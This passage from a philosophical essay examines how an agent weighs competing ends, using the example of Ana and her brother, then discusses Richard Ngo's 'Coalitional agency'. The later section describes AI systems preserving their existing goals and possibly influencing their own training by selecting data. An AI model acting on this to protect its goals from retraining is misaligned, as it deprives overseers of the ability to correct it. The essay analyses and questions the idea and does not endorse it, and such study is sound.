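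Ana's case suggests that avoiding the regress is a weak reason to choose a rule. If she uses a sum to choose between rules, she will keep the sum, but anyone who starts with the Nash or egalitarian rule will keep that rule too. Her regress may also differ from Plant's. His agent is looking for the correct method and could find evidence for it, but if there is no correct rule for combining Ana's ends, she has nothing to discover at the next level.

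She can stop looking for a further rule, because a decision doesn't need an endless series of earlier decisions to support it. People follow rules of inference without first choosing a rule for choosing them. At some level she uses a rule she didn't select by another rule, but she can still criticise it if it gives terrible results. For example, she can reject a scale that would have her abandon her brother because she had an opportunity to destroy his medicine. Such criticism may eliminate many rules without narrowing them to one.

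### Is it a defect to depend on history?

A goal can be arbitrary because no reason favours it over the alternatives, or because it depends on something irrelevant. Suppose Ana learns that r would have been half as large if she had bargained a day later. She should reconsider, because the date has nothing to do with how much either end matters. But suppose she learns that r would have been lower if she hadn't spent years looking after her brother. She may reasonably be untroubled, because those years are part of why he matters to her. Everything a person cares about has some cause, and learning the cause gives her a reason to reconsider only if she can't endorse its influence.

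A person's history can also help show what they value. Pettigrew compares two people who ask for a priest on their deathbeds. Bill has been an atheist all his life and has always valued facing death without religious comfort, but now he is terrified. Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values haven't changed and that he is giving in to temptation. Brenda was also an atheist, but seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* at the Vatican converted her, and she was fatally injured on the way home. Her request seems to express what she now values. The two requests are the same, and the main reason to treat them differently is the history behind them.

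Starting strength is harder to defend as a source of weights, because an end can be strong without being important to the person. If Ana practises scales compulsively, her music strongly influences what she does, but she may still think it deserves less of her life. A rule that copies this strength into its weights would make her compulsion permanent. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, since they are also a starting point and would favour her desk. The better test is whether she still accepts the weights when she considers what they would have her give up.

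### Ngo on coalitions and initial conditions

Richard Ngo applies a similar idea to AI systems in *Coalitional agency*. Earlier in the same series of essays, he had argued that as AI systems become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematic, until they converge on maximising something simple that people would find worthless. Here he considers that this might not happen, because an AI may protect the goals it already has. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued, almost any agent would find it useful to preserve its goals, whatever those goals are.

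Preserving its goals perfectly would be awkward for an agent that learns. Ngo imagines a medieval believer whose main goal is for his soul to reach heaven, and who later discovers that neither souls nor heaven exist. He could keep the goal only by acting on elaborate hypotheses in which God exists after all. It would make more sense to drop the goal or replace it with a similar one, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. So Ngo expects agents to compromise between keeping their goals and making them more systematic.

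Ngo makes three assumptions about how they do this. An agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests. The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal bargains with the others. Finally, outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements. Under these assumptions, he says, the way an agent's goals develop is "highly sensitive to initial conditions". Even an unsophisticated goal could keep its influence if it secured it early, just as his own childhood goals still affect what he does.

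Ngo calls these ideas speculative and vague, and each assumption is open to doubt. Training may change an AI's goals whether or not the AI has settled on a compromise among them, although he suggests that a capable AI could influence its own training, for example by selecting the data. Nothing outside the agent enforces a bargain between its earlier and later selves. He hopes that agents will keep such bargains anyway, because an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. This gives an agent a reason to be reliable, but it could have a stronger reason to break a commitment it made in ignorance if keeping it would badly set back its current goals.

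Bargaining alone doesn't make goals very sensitive to where they start. In Ana's case, the weighted Nash solution shifts only gradually as music gains power, while the weighted sum jumps when r passes 1.5. The sensitivity Ngo describes comes mainly from goals that use an early advantage to protect their share.

His picture conflicts with the idea that agents will have similar final goals once they are rational enough. Structural rationality was always weak support for that idea, since Harsanyi's theorem allows any ratio of weights. Even the convergence in Ngo's earlier argument comes from a pressure towards simplicity, which would give an agent no reason to think the simple goal was worth having. If some ends really are worth more than others, rational agents might converge by recognising this, but they would have to respond to the reasons for valuing those ends more, as well as plan coherently.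 An AI could become much better at planning while the balance between its goals still reflected which of them had gained influence early in its training.
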